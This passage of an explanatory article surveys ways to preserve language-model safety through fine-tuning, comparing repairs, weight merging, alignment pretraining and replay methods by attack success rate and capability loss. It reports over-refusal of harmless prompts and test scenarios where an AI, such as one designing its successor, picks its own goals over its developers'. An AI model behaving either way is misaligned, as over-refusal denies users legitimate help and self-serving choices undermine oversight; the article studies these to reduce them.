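The repair's effect on the model's other abilities depended on how they had fine-tuned it. For Llama versions trained with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the repair changed scores on three general tests by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. The larger losses on yes-or-no reading questions, mentioned earlier, came after full training. A model with an ASR of 0% can also over-refuse, which general-knowledge tests don't measure. Xue and colleagues' model, for example, refused almost every harmless prompt that sounded harmful.

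Researchers often call the loss of capability from safety training a "safety tax", and this loss can be much larger for reasoning models. In the experiments described earlier, Jiang and colleagues' distilled model lost much of its coding ability after training on short safe answers. Plaut's agents also lost nearly all of their helpfulness gain when safety training came last. A short repair may reduce a chat model's capabilities only slightly, but a long final safety stage can undo much of what the model learned in the previous stage.

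MagMax merges the safety-trained and task-trained models without further training. For each weight, it keeps whichever model's change from the pretrained value is larger. If safety training lowered a weight by 0.03 and task training raised it by 0.02, the merged model keeps the decrease. In *Unforgotten Safety*, merging reduced the attack success rate after GSM8K training from 66.0% to 16.0%, but it also reduced the share of code problems solved to 14.6%, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing each weight separately may break up groups of weights that need to change together.

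### Starting before post-training

Another approach is to teach the model good behavior during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and must choose between its developers' goals and its own. On questions about topics covered by the extra synthetic documents, the base model trained on those documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On other topics, the rates were 6% and 40%.

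Much of the difference remained after later training. With the same SFT and DPO, and a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates on the related questions were 9% and 34%. The paper also reports that the effect persisted through further harmless training.

These results are about misalignment, and choosing well for an imaginary AI is different from refusing a user's harmful request. The SFT and DPO data also included safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would survive training for helpfulness alone. *Safety Mid-Training*, described in the first section, is more relevant because it measured harmful answers after SFT without safety prompts.

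Average scores on seven capability tests fell by two to four points, and each full training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A developer with an existing base model could do much less training. Models trained on the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, and the researchers did not test it with reinforcement learning.

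### Which remedy suits whom?

A developer that controls the whole pipeline can put safety examples in every stage. In preference training, it can also remove pairs that reward harmful compliance. In reinforcement learning, it can reward safe answers, as Zhan and colleagues did for their search models. Because it has the original safety data and the resources to test for over-refusal after each stage, it has little reason to rely on a single repair at the end.

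A fine-tuning service has the safety data too, but it can't assume that its customers' data are harmless, so DER is a better choice than some methods that look equally good on harmless data. When 10% of the GSM8K data was harmful, the ASR was 2.3% with DER and 16.6% with A-GEM. With 20% harmful data, it was 3.5% with DER and 55.6% with LwF. The service would still need to reduce DER's over-refusal, perhaps by storing more harmless prompts that sound alarming.

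Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model at home usually has neither the original safety data nor much computing power. They can still use a low learning rate with a gradual start, which takes almost no extra computing power, and easily add about 50 carefully checked safety examples to a small dataset. In Yong and Bach's experiment, that many restored refusals in a reasoning model without weakening its reasoning. The model can write the requests itself, but a person or a separate guard model should check the answers, because training on Llama 3's uncorrected answers gave almost no protection.
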